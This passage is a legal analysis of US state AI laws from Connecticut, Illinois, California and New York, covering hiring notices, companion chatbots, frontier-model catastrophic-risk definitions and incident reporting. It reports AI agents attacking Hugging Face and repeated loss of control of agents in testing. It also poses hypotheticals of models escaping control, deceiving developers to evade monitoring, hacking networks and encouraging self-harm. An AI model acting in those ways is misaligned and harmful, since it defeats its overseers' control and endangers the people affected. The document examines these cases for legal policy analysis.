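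Colorado's legislators made a similar trade a year later, but in Connecticut it was not enough. CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) complained that the amendment removed every exemption except the one for HIPAA, so every business would have to make disclosures. That slightly overstates the change, because the text also exempted federal contractors. The Connecticut General Assembly's record of the bill contains a Senate vote but no House vote.

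### Separate topics in place of "high-risk"

Governor Lamont signed Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 on May 27, 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). Its official title is *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), but lawyers commonly call it the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, or CART Act, according to *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Law* (Burns and Pitcher, 2026). *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (Davis Polk, 2026) describes it as a law that most states would have passed as six bills. Each part has its own definitions.

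| Term or duty | SB 2, April 2024 | SB 2, as the Senate passed it in 2025 | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | risk of "unjustified" treatment or impact | dropped | dropped |
| High-risk AI system | makes or is a "controlling factor" in a consequential decision | makes or is a substantial factor in one | dropped |
| Consequential decision | education, employment, housing and other areas | six areas, without insurance or health care | only an "employment-related decision" |
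| Substantial factor | not the main test | assists and is "capable of altering the outcome" | "meaningfully alters the outcome" |
| Developer and deployer | both owe reasonable care | only deployers and other businesses owe disclosures | both owe duties, for employment technology only |

The first duties began on October 1, 2026. Companies that sell AI subscriptions must disclose key terms and any limits on use. Makers of image, audio and video generators with more than a million monthly users must, where reasonable, embed data showing that AI created or altered the content. Employers that file federal mass-layoff notices must tell the state whether the layoffs relate to AI or another technological change. None of these duties depends on a decision about a particular person.

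Connecticut lost coverage of housing when it moved to rules on specific topics. The 2025 bill would have entitled tenants to notice and reasons if a landlord rejected them based on an AI assistant's ranking. The 2026 act's rules on automated decisions cover only employment, so it doesn't give tenants that right.

### Notices for job applicants

From October 1, 2027, a Connecticut employer that uses covered technology must notify an applicant or employee in writing before it makes the employment decision. The notice must give the technology's trade name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it will analyze, and the sources of that data. The act does not require the employer to explain a rejection, correct wrong data or hear an appeal. A developer must supply the information its customer needs for the notice, but only if the product was marketed, configured or sold for employment decisions.

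The act keeps the term "substantial factor" from SB 2 but defines it more strictly. In 2025, an output qualified if it could alter the outcome. Under the 2026 act, it must be a factor that "meaningfully alters" the outcome. But the employer owes the notice before the decision, when it can't know whether the output will do that. If a recruiter sees a score of 41 and would have rejected the applicant anyway, the employer can argue afterwards that the score altered nothing and that it owed no notice. A cautious employer will notify everyone, but a less cautious one can wait for the attorney general to prove that a score changed a result.

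The act also excludes employment decisions "made with respect to" productivity monitoring. This wording could let an employer claim the exclusion after firing a warehouse packer because software recorded a low scanning rate. The packer would have a good counterargument, since the act expressly covers discharge and a dismissal is more than monitoring.

Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. For violations up to December 31, 2027, which covers only the first three months the rules apply, the attorney general may first give a company sixty days to fix the problem.

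Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* says that the act requires no risk assessments and does not address "algorithmic discrimination." The act does not use that term, but it does change how discrimination cases work. Since October 2026, an employer accused of discrimination cannot use its reliance on automated technology as a defense. A court or the state's civil-rights commission may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recently, and what it did about the results, much as under California's employment regulations.

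Connecticut's amendments do not change the meaning of discrimination. An applicant whom a tool ranked lower because of age has whatever claim state law already gave, and the employer can't defend against it by blaming the software. The rule barring that defense appears only in the provisions on employers, not those on employment agencies. A court would probably reject the same defense from a staffing agency, but the act does not require it to.

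### Companion chatbots and frontier developers

Connecticut's chatbot rules begin on January 1, 2027, and apply to an *artificial intelligence companion*, a system that gives human-like responses and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Because the definition depends on what the product can do, a general-purpose assistant that remembers earlier conversations might qualify even if nobody sells it as a companion. The act excludes a company that supplies the underlying model if it does not "solely determine" how the product meets its users. A model developer that shares those choices with an app maker could avoid the duties.

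An operator must have a protocol that detects signs of suicide risk and includes measures to prevent output encouraging self-harm. If the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under eighteen, its safeguards must meet industry standards and also cover romantic conversation and techniques such as feigning loneliness when the user tries to leave. In the case of the teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm, the attorney general would need to show that the safeguards were missing or inadequate. The attorney general would not need to prove that the company wanted that result, which Texas's manipulation ban does require. A company with good safeguards might comply even if they failed once.

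The act protects employees who report dangers at frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the incident must involve a model either giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight.

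Developers may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also set up an anonymous reporting process by January 1, 2027. But the section does not require developers to test their models or withhold dangerous ones, and the maximum penalty for a violation is $1,000. If a frontier model helped a user work towards a biological weapon, the attorney general could act under this section over the developer's treatment of an employee who had warned about it, but not over the model's assistance to the user.

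An AI agent that disrupts one company's computers would rarely cause $1 billion in damage. Even if it did, the act would only protect employees who reported the risk. Legislators left the broader questions to a working group. By February 1, 2027, the group must propose legislation on general-purpose models, a subject the Senate cut from SB 2 in 2025, and recommend how to divide liability when agents act for small businesses.

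### Illinois and the effect of discrimination

Illinois's House Bill 3773, which took effect on January 1, 2026, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general civil-rights statute. An employer violates the law if its use of AI "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" because of a protected trait, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026). Workforce Bulletin's *Illinois Proposed Notice Rules for Complying with Workplace AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) lists recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline and discharge among the covered decisions. Covering recruitment and hiring suggests that "employees" includes applicants.

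The law has no high-risk category, so an employer can't avoid it by showing that its tool was only an aid. *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026) quotes a definition of AI about as broad as Connecticut's. Under that definition, a recruiter who pastes CVs into a general-purpose assistant is using AI, regardless of the assistant's terms of use.

Illinois and Texas reach opposite results for the tool that ranks older applicants lower. Texas's act requires proof of intent to discriminate, while an Illinois applicant has to prove a discriminatory effect. If the vendor's own test had shown the lower rankings, the test would be direct evidence of the violation in Illinois, but in Texas it would mostly prove that the vendor knew about them.

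A gap in the rankings still would not decide the case. *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*, published by SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, calls the law a "blanket ban" on AI tools that subject people to discrimination, but notes that the legislature did not define discrimination specifically for algorithms. Courts will presumably apply ordinary civil-rights law, including the employer's usual defense that a practice is necessary for the job.

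HB 3773 also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. A tool that favors nearby zip codes might screen out most applicants of one race in a segregated city. The employer could reply that it used the codes as a proxy for commuting time, not race. The ban on discriminatory effects would still apply, so a rejected applicant would not need to prove that the codes were a proxy for race.

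SHRM adds that individuals can enforce the Human Rights Act by filing a charge with the state or a civil complaint in court. An applicant does not have to persuade an attorney general to take the case, as they would under the Colorado and Texas acts. But the applicant needs to know that the employer used AI and to find evidence about how it treated other people. Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment* observes that the amendment does not prescribe steps that employers must take to prevent discriminatory outcomes. The amendment therefore does not require employers to test their tools.

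HB 3773 covers only employment, so it does not reach the other four test harms: the tenant ranking, the chatbot, the damaged computers and the biological weapon. A landlord who uses an assistant to rank tenants may violate housing-discrimination law, but not this amendment, which also gives the tenants no right to notice. The amendment bans only conduct by employers, so an applicant who wants to hold the tool's vendor responsible would need another legal theory.

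### Illinois's missing notice rules

Employers must also give notice when they use AI in these decisions, but the statute leaves the details to the Illinois Department of Human Rights. Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Draft AI Notice Regulations* (2025), which covers a December 2025 draft, summarizes the duty as applying when AI "influences or facilitates" a decision, a low threshold. The department formally proposed rules on May 15, 2026, and its *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) lists a June 10 hearing and a June 29 comment deadline. The proposal would have required employers to tell workers and applicants how they used AI and what kinds of data it considered, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

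The department then withdrew the proposal and canceled the hearing. Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that the department cited a need to work with other state agencies. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) states that the statutory duties remain in effect. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have issued a replacement. Illinois employers must therefore give notice without a rule specifying its timing or contents, and an applicant who receives a vague notice has little basis for judging whether it is adequate. The ban on discriminatory effects does not depend on the rules, so applicants can already sue under it.

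## California and New York laws on catastrophic risk

Connecticut's definition of a catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025. That law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulate the companies that train the largest AI models, whether or not anyone uses those models to make decisions about jobs, housing or loans. They are among the few state laws that could apply when a model helps someone build a weapon. But the harms they define are very large, and both states dropped earlier wording that would have covered smaller incidents.

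### SB 1047 and the governor's objection

California's legislature first passed a bill on these models in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to *covered models*, defined as those whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The term also included models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

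The bill listed four *critical harms* that a covered model might cause or materially enable:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it
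- other grave harms of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties", and the last item in its list of critical harms was open-ended. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a critical harm. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down and, from 2026, had to hire an outside auditor every year.

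According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft of the bill let a developer make a "positive safety determination" only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a "hazardous capability". The final bill required reasonable care instead, which is easier to satisfy because a developer can document its tests but can hardly rule out every ability a model might have.

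Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by the cost and scale of their training instead of their risks, and warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments" and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

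Newsom was right that training computation is only a rough guide to danger, but a test based on use, like the ones in Colorado's laws, would not cover someone at home who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon.

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which, like the vetoed bill, covers models based on the computation used to train them, regardless of how customers use them. It drops the earlier bill's condition that training cost more than $100 million. His objection therefore also applies to SB 53. The main difference between the bills is that SB 53 imposes much lighter duties.

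### The models and companies that SB 53 covers

Before Newsom signed the bill, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that it would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk. The law has been in force since January 1, 2026.

The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer must include later training in the count. For example, if it used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for the original training run and 0.3 × 10²⁶ for later reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law covers the model.

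A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report certain incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety plan and summarize their risk assessments.

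The attorney general's fines also apply only to large frontier developers. A startup that had raised billions of dollars from investors, trained a frontier model and earned $400 million in a year would be legally required to report a serious incident. But the attorney general could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to report it.

California legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be needed. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but it doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk."

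### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Like Connecticut's act, SB 53 limits a *catastrophic risk* to a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model must contribute materially to the harm and do at least one of three things in that incident:

1. give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
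2. carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
3. evade the control of its developer or user

A harm can be large enough and still fall outside this definition. Suppose doctors at several hospitals follow a frontier model's wrong advice about a drug, and 60 patients die. The deaths would not count because the model gave no help with a weapon, committed none of the listed crimes and remained under control.

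The words "single incident" could also decide a case. If an AI agent steals $30 million from each of 40 banks, the losses total $1.2 billion. That would exceed the floor if the thefts were one coordinated attack, but not if they were separate incidents over a year. The law does not define an incident. SB 1047 would have let the state add up the damage from "a series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure.

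SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially. It also excludes risks from information that the public could already find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer whose model helped with a weapon would probably argue that the facts were already online. If the model combined scattered papers, corrected the user's mistakes and adapted a method to the user's equipment, the attorney general could answer that it did more than repeat those facts. Proving that would take expert testimony that would itself be dangerous to publish.

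### Incidents a developer must report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

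| Incident | What makes it reportable |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs | death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | resulting harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk |

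Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights both become reportable once one person is injured, a far lower threshold than the one for catastrophic risk. But property damage alone does not make either reportable. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the loss of control would not be reportable. The theft of a model's weights would not be reportable until somebody was hurt, even though a warning would be most useful earlier, while the thief was still learning to use the model.

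SB 53's whistleblower section uses broader definitions that cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the computation threshold. A safety employee who warns the attorney general about a smaller model may therefore have legal protection even though the company's public safety plan doesn't have to mention that model.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendments

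New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with wording closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a *critical harm* as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

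Computation thresholds can miss models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The smaller model can acquire similar abilities with much less computation. New York's 2025 text covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. SB 53 does not mention distillation, so a distilled model probably falls outside it unless its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

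The 2025 text also defined *safety incident* broadly. A developer had to report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously without a user's request, if its weights escaped, if important controls failed, or if someone used it without authorization. The event did not have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Her criticism was reasonable for the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", a phrase the bill did not explain. It was less fair to the definition of critical harm, which had numerical minimums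 and a short list of causes.

The amendments, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced most of New York's definitions with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes the amended law as mostly California's text, with several provisions of New York's original kept. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Element | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 |
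|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than 10²⁶ | more than 10²⁶ | more than 10²⁶ |
| Cost of computation | more than $100 million | none | more than $100 million | none |
| Cheaper models derived from a covered one | fine-tuned, above set thresholds | no separate rule | distilled, if computation cost more than $5 million | no separate rule |
| Developers with the fullest duties | all developers of covered models | more than $500 million in revenue | more than $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | more than $500 million in revenue |
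| Deaths or serious injuries | "mass casualties" | more than 50 | 100 or more | more than 50 |
| Damage | at least $500 million | more than $1 billion | at least $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | yes | no | yes | no |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

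New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's SB 53 in a few respects. The RAISE Act requires a safety plan to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their major owners and to pay a share of the cost of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Unlike SB 53, however, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

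The new office may adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. It could perhaps use that power to ask about safety control failures that hurt nobody. A developer would object that legislators had just removed a duty to report such failures, and that an agency cannot restore it by regulation.

### An incident that kills 40 people

Suppose a user follows a frontier model's instructions for making a toxic gas and releases it in a train station, killing 40 people and seriously injuring nobody else. The incident would not meet the casualty threshold in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. If the gas had also seriously injured 11 survivors, the total would be 51 and the incident would meet the threshold.

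Whether the developer must report the 40 deaths depends on what it means for a catastrophic risk to "materialize". On a strict reading, the risk is that more than 50 people will be killed or seriously injured, and that did not happen. The attorney general could argue that the relevant risk was a gas attack capable of killing hundreds, and that this risk did materialize even though fewer people died. SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally, which supports the attorney general. But the strict reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of a numerical threshold, and a developer that relied on it would have a reasonable defense.

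The other grounds for requiring a report do not apply here, because the developer did not lose control of the model, nobody stole the weights, and the model did not deceive the developer. If the 40 people had instead died because a model escaped its developer's control and disabled hospital equipment, the developer would have had to report the incident after the first injury.

The two earlier texts, SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act, avoid most of this difficulty. Forty deaths would not have been a critical harm under the 2025 RAISE Act, but the failure of safeguards that should have blocked the instructions could have been a reportable safety incident. SB 1047 had a similar category of incident, and a court might well have regarded 40 deaths as "mass casualties" in any case.

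### An incident that causes $300 million in damage

Suppose an AI agent running on a frontier model breaks into a payment company's network without human direction and destroys $300 million worth of records, but nobody is hurt. This is the kind of cyberattack SB 53 describes, but the damage is less than a third of the law's $1 billion floor. It would also have been below SB 1047's $500 million floor.

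If the payment company's shares then lost $900 million in value, the total would come to $1.2 billion, but neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act counts a loss in the value of equity. Lost sales are harder to classify, because both laws define property to include "intangible property" and a court would have to decide whether they qualify.

The developer would probably not have to report this attack in California or, from January, in New York. Loss of control counts only if it injures someone. The attorney general could argue that the agent tricked the developer's monitoring systems in a way that showed an increased risk of a billion-dollar attack, but the agent may have deceived only the victim. Under SB 1047 or the 2025 RAISE Act, the attorney general could have relied on the agent's autonomous behavior alone if it showed that a critical harm had become more likely.

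### The duty to publish a plan and follow it

Large frontier developers also have duties that apply before any incident. Under SB 53, they must write, publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does to reduce the risks, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

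The casualty and damage thresholds determine which risks the plan must address, but the attorney general does not have to prove that anyone died. If a developer's plan says that outside experts will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and the developer then releases one without those tests, it has violated SB 53 even if the model turns out to be harmless. After the 40 deaths or the $300 million attack, the attorney general could also examine whether the developer had broken its own plan, even if the incident was too small to report.

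Much then depends on what the company chose to promise. In an early analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks. A developer that promises to consult experts "where appropriate" can keep that promise with little effort. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its plan, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to word it vaguely.

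Publishing the plans limits this somewhat, because customers, journalists and competitors can compare them. A company that makes a material change to its plan must publish a justification within 30 days, and it is barred from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. But the fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

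### How legislators negotiated the floors

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk became broader in one respect during the negotiations. The draft in the committee's early analysis required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the first threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Other changes narrowed the bill. In September 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed new exemptions for publicly available information, lost equity value and lawful federal activity. It also noted that some kinds of critical safety incident now covered only those that "actually result in harm". This harm requirement probably matters more than the lower casualty threshold, because disasters that kill between 51 and 100 people are rare, while a developer may see many thefts, escapes and control failures that injure nobody.

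Legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. High harm thresholds help by keeping ordinary software failures out of a reporting system meant for disasters. Without them, a small office might receive hundreds of minor reports and overlook an important one. Victims of an attack below the threshold, such as one causing $300 million in damage, can still sue under other laws.

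That argument is stronger for the definition of catastrophic risk than for the reporting duty. The state can learn the most from near-disasters, and SB 53 leaves out most of these. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that Wiener considers this omission a mistake.

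OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) but has since also asked for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It made the request about ten days before the legislature adjourned for the year, and legislators do not appear to have changed the law's definitions in that time.

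### Reports and enforcement so far

Nobody outside the state government and the companies can tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized summaries starting January 1, 2027, and New York's first report is due a year later.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its latest models, including on "loss of control", despite committing to do so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If that is correct, OpenAI may have broken its own plan, and California's attorney general could punish that without proving any harm.

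The allegation also fits an earlier prediction about enforcement. SB 53 does not provide for audits or inspections, and Americans for Responsible Innovation concluded in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders can notice a missing document fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to discover that a company published its assessment and skipped a test it had promised to run.

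As of early December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta does not appear to have brought a separate claim under SB 53. He sued OpenAI over the break-in on November 16, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the legal grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, so Bonta could still use a violation of SB 53 as part of his claim under it.

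The remedies help explain Bonta's choice. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). SB 53 lets the attorney general seek fines, but it expressly provides for court orders against a developer only when an employee sues under its whistleblower rules. Both SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act would have let the attorney general ask for such orders.

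Bonta's complaint also shows how much the reporting duty leaves out. According to Xinhua, he alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 requires companies to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If so, other labs may have similar incidents that they don't have to report either.

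### Illinois and other states

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law's scope and substance as very similar to those of the California and New York laws. The Illinois law combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's higher fines for repeat violations, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

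The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The auditor must examine whether the company complies with the rules on safety plans. This addresses the risk that a company secretly skips a promised test, but not the risk that it promises very little. DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state agency an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report, so the company initially decides what the state may read.

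In October, American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still counted California, New York and Illinois as the states with laws on catastrophic risk. Connecticut's 2026 act uses similar definitions but mainly protects employees who report dangers. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which directs officials to study independent verification of AI systems. Because California, New York and Illinois now use much the same terms, one state's interpretation of a "critical safety incident" could influence the others, although a California ruling would not bind a New York court. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise expects California's decisions on implementing SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

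### What SB 813 adds

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, creates a system for approving organizations that assess AI risks but does not define any new harm. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for *independent verification organizations*, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law does not require developers to hire one.

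The first version of the bill would have had much larger legal effects. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm. A victim does not have to overcome a presumption, but the developer can still show the audit to a jury.

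In August 2026 legislators also removed a proposed AI safety commission and a requirement that the state write its own safety standards. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed those cuts but called the system premature. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the group feared more fragmented regulation, while OpenAI supported the bill. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state from 2029.

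SB 813 expressly lets developers decide whether to undergo audits, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) could suggest otherwise by calling the two laws "new audit requirements". SB 813 could still be useful for harms below SB 53's floors, because its definition of AI has no computation threshold and approved organizations can assess risks that are not catastrophic. A company that sells a small AI agent could volunteer for an assessment of whether the agent might damage customers' files, but the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer.

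### The five test harms and the frontier laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover the hiring tool that ranks older applicants lower or the assistant that ranks tenants. Even if both tools ran on frontier models, biased rankings do not involve a weapon, a listed crime or a model escaping control.

The companion chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm also falls far short of a catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that harms more than 50 people. The attorney general might try to treat it as a critical safety incident involving "loss of control", since neither law defines that term and one injury is enough. If the chatbot was built on a frontier model and broke its developer's rules about self-harm, it was out of control in a loose sense. But the phrase more naturally describes a model that the developer can no longer direct or stop, and the developer could have switched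 this one off at any time.

Of the test harms, a frontier model giving a user expert help towards a biological weapon best fits the definition of catastrophic risk. Such a weapon could foreseeably kill more than 50 people, so a large developer's plan must address the danger before anyone is hurt. It is less clear whether the developer breaks the law when its model gives that help. If the user never completes the weapon, no harm results and there is probably no incident to report. The attorney general would have to show that the developer failed to follow its plan, left out a required document or misled the public. Under SB 1047 or the 2025 RAISE Act, the attorney general could have argued that the developer should not have released the model at all.

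An AI agent that damages another company's computers meets part of the definition of catastrophic risk if it runs on a frontier model and acts without meaningful oversight. But if it deleted files by mistake while doing its assigned task, it may not have carried out a "cyberattack", a word that neither law defines. Even a cyberattack would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Neither law's duties to plan for catastrophic risks and report incidents apply if the agent runs on a model below the computation threshold.

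## AI agents and harms that involve no decision about a person

A hiring or lending tool produces a score, and a business then acts on it. An AI agent can produce the score, act on it and begin the next task without waiting for anyone. Both fit the broad definitions of AI in the state acts, but later terms in those acts, especially "decision", "consumer", "deployer" and "intended use", suit scoring tools better than agents.

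### An agent that cancels a policy

Suppose a Colorado insurance broker with authority to cancel policies has an AI agent manage its clients' accounts. The agent reads a client's file, overlooks the March payment because the bank misspelled the client's name, marks the account overdue and cancels the client's home insurance. Colorado's 2026 act probably applies, because insurance is one of its listed areas and a consequential decision includes an "action" about a consumer. An insurer that ran the same agent would usually count as compliant under the act's insurance exemption.

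The number of decisions the agent made is harder to determine. If every step were a decision, the broker would owe the client a notice even for a database search. If only the cancellation counts, the mistake happened in an earlier step that was not a decision. The material influence test mostly solves this problem, because marking the account overdue was an output that led to the cancellation. The broker must describe the technology's role, and the client can have the payment record corrected. But an agent may take hundreds of steps, and the broker can explain the result only if it kept a log of them. Version numbers and change logs, which count as compliance records under the act, would identify the product the broker used but not the steps the agent took.

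California's privacy regulations avoid the problem of counting steps because their test is whether technology replaced a human decision, which it clearly did here. They still would not cover the cancellation, because insurance is no longer on California's list.

If the client instead asks a personal AI assistant to reduce the household's bills, and the assistant cancels the same policy, the client loses the same insurance. But no business has made a decision about the client, so probably nobody owes the client a notice or a review.

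### Acting on a folder

In Colorado's statute, "action" covers more than a formal decision, but the action must still be about a consumer. Suppose a lender's AI agent, told to free up storage space, deletes a folder that holds 300 loan applications. None of the applicants gets a loan, but the agent acted on a folder and used no information about the applicants. The attorney general could argue that the deletion was an action relating to lending. The lender would answer that the deletion was not about any applicant, and that the statute excludes activities related to system reliability.

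If a second agent closes the 300 applications as incomplete, each closure is about one applicant, so the act probably applies. The lender would have to explain the closures, even though the deletion caused the loss.

An agent that damages a stranger's computers is further outside these laws. Decision-based laws assume that a person and a business are already dealing with each other, as a loan applicant and a lender are, so the business knows whom to notify beforehand and whom to offer a review afterwards. If a company's agent wipes the server of a clinic that has no dealings with the company, the company would not have known to notify the clinic in advance, and an appeal would not restore the clinic's files.

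### Who deploys an agent that another agent started?

Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to find candidates for warehouse jobs. That agent starts a second one, supplied by another company, to search, and the second starts a third to rank the candidates. The state acts put duties on persons, so an agent cannot be a deployer. The attorney general has to identify a person who used the agent that did the ranking.

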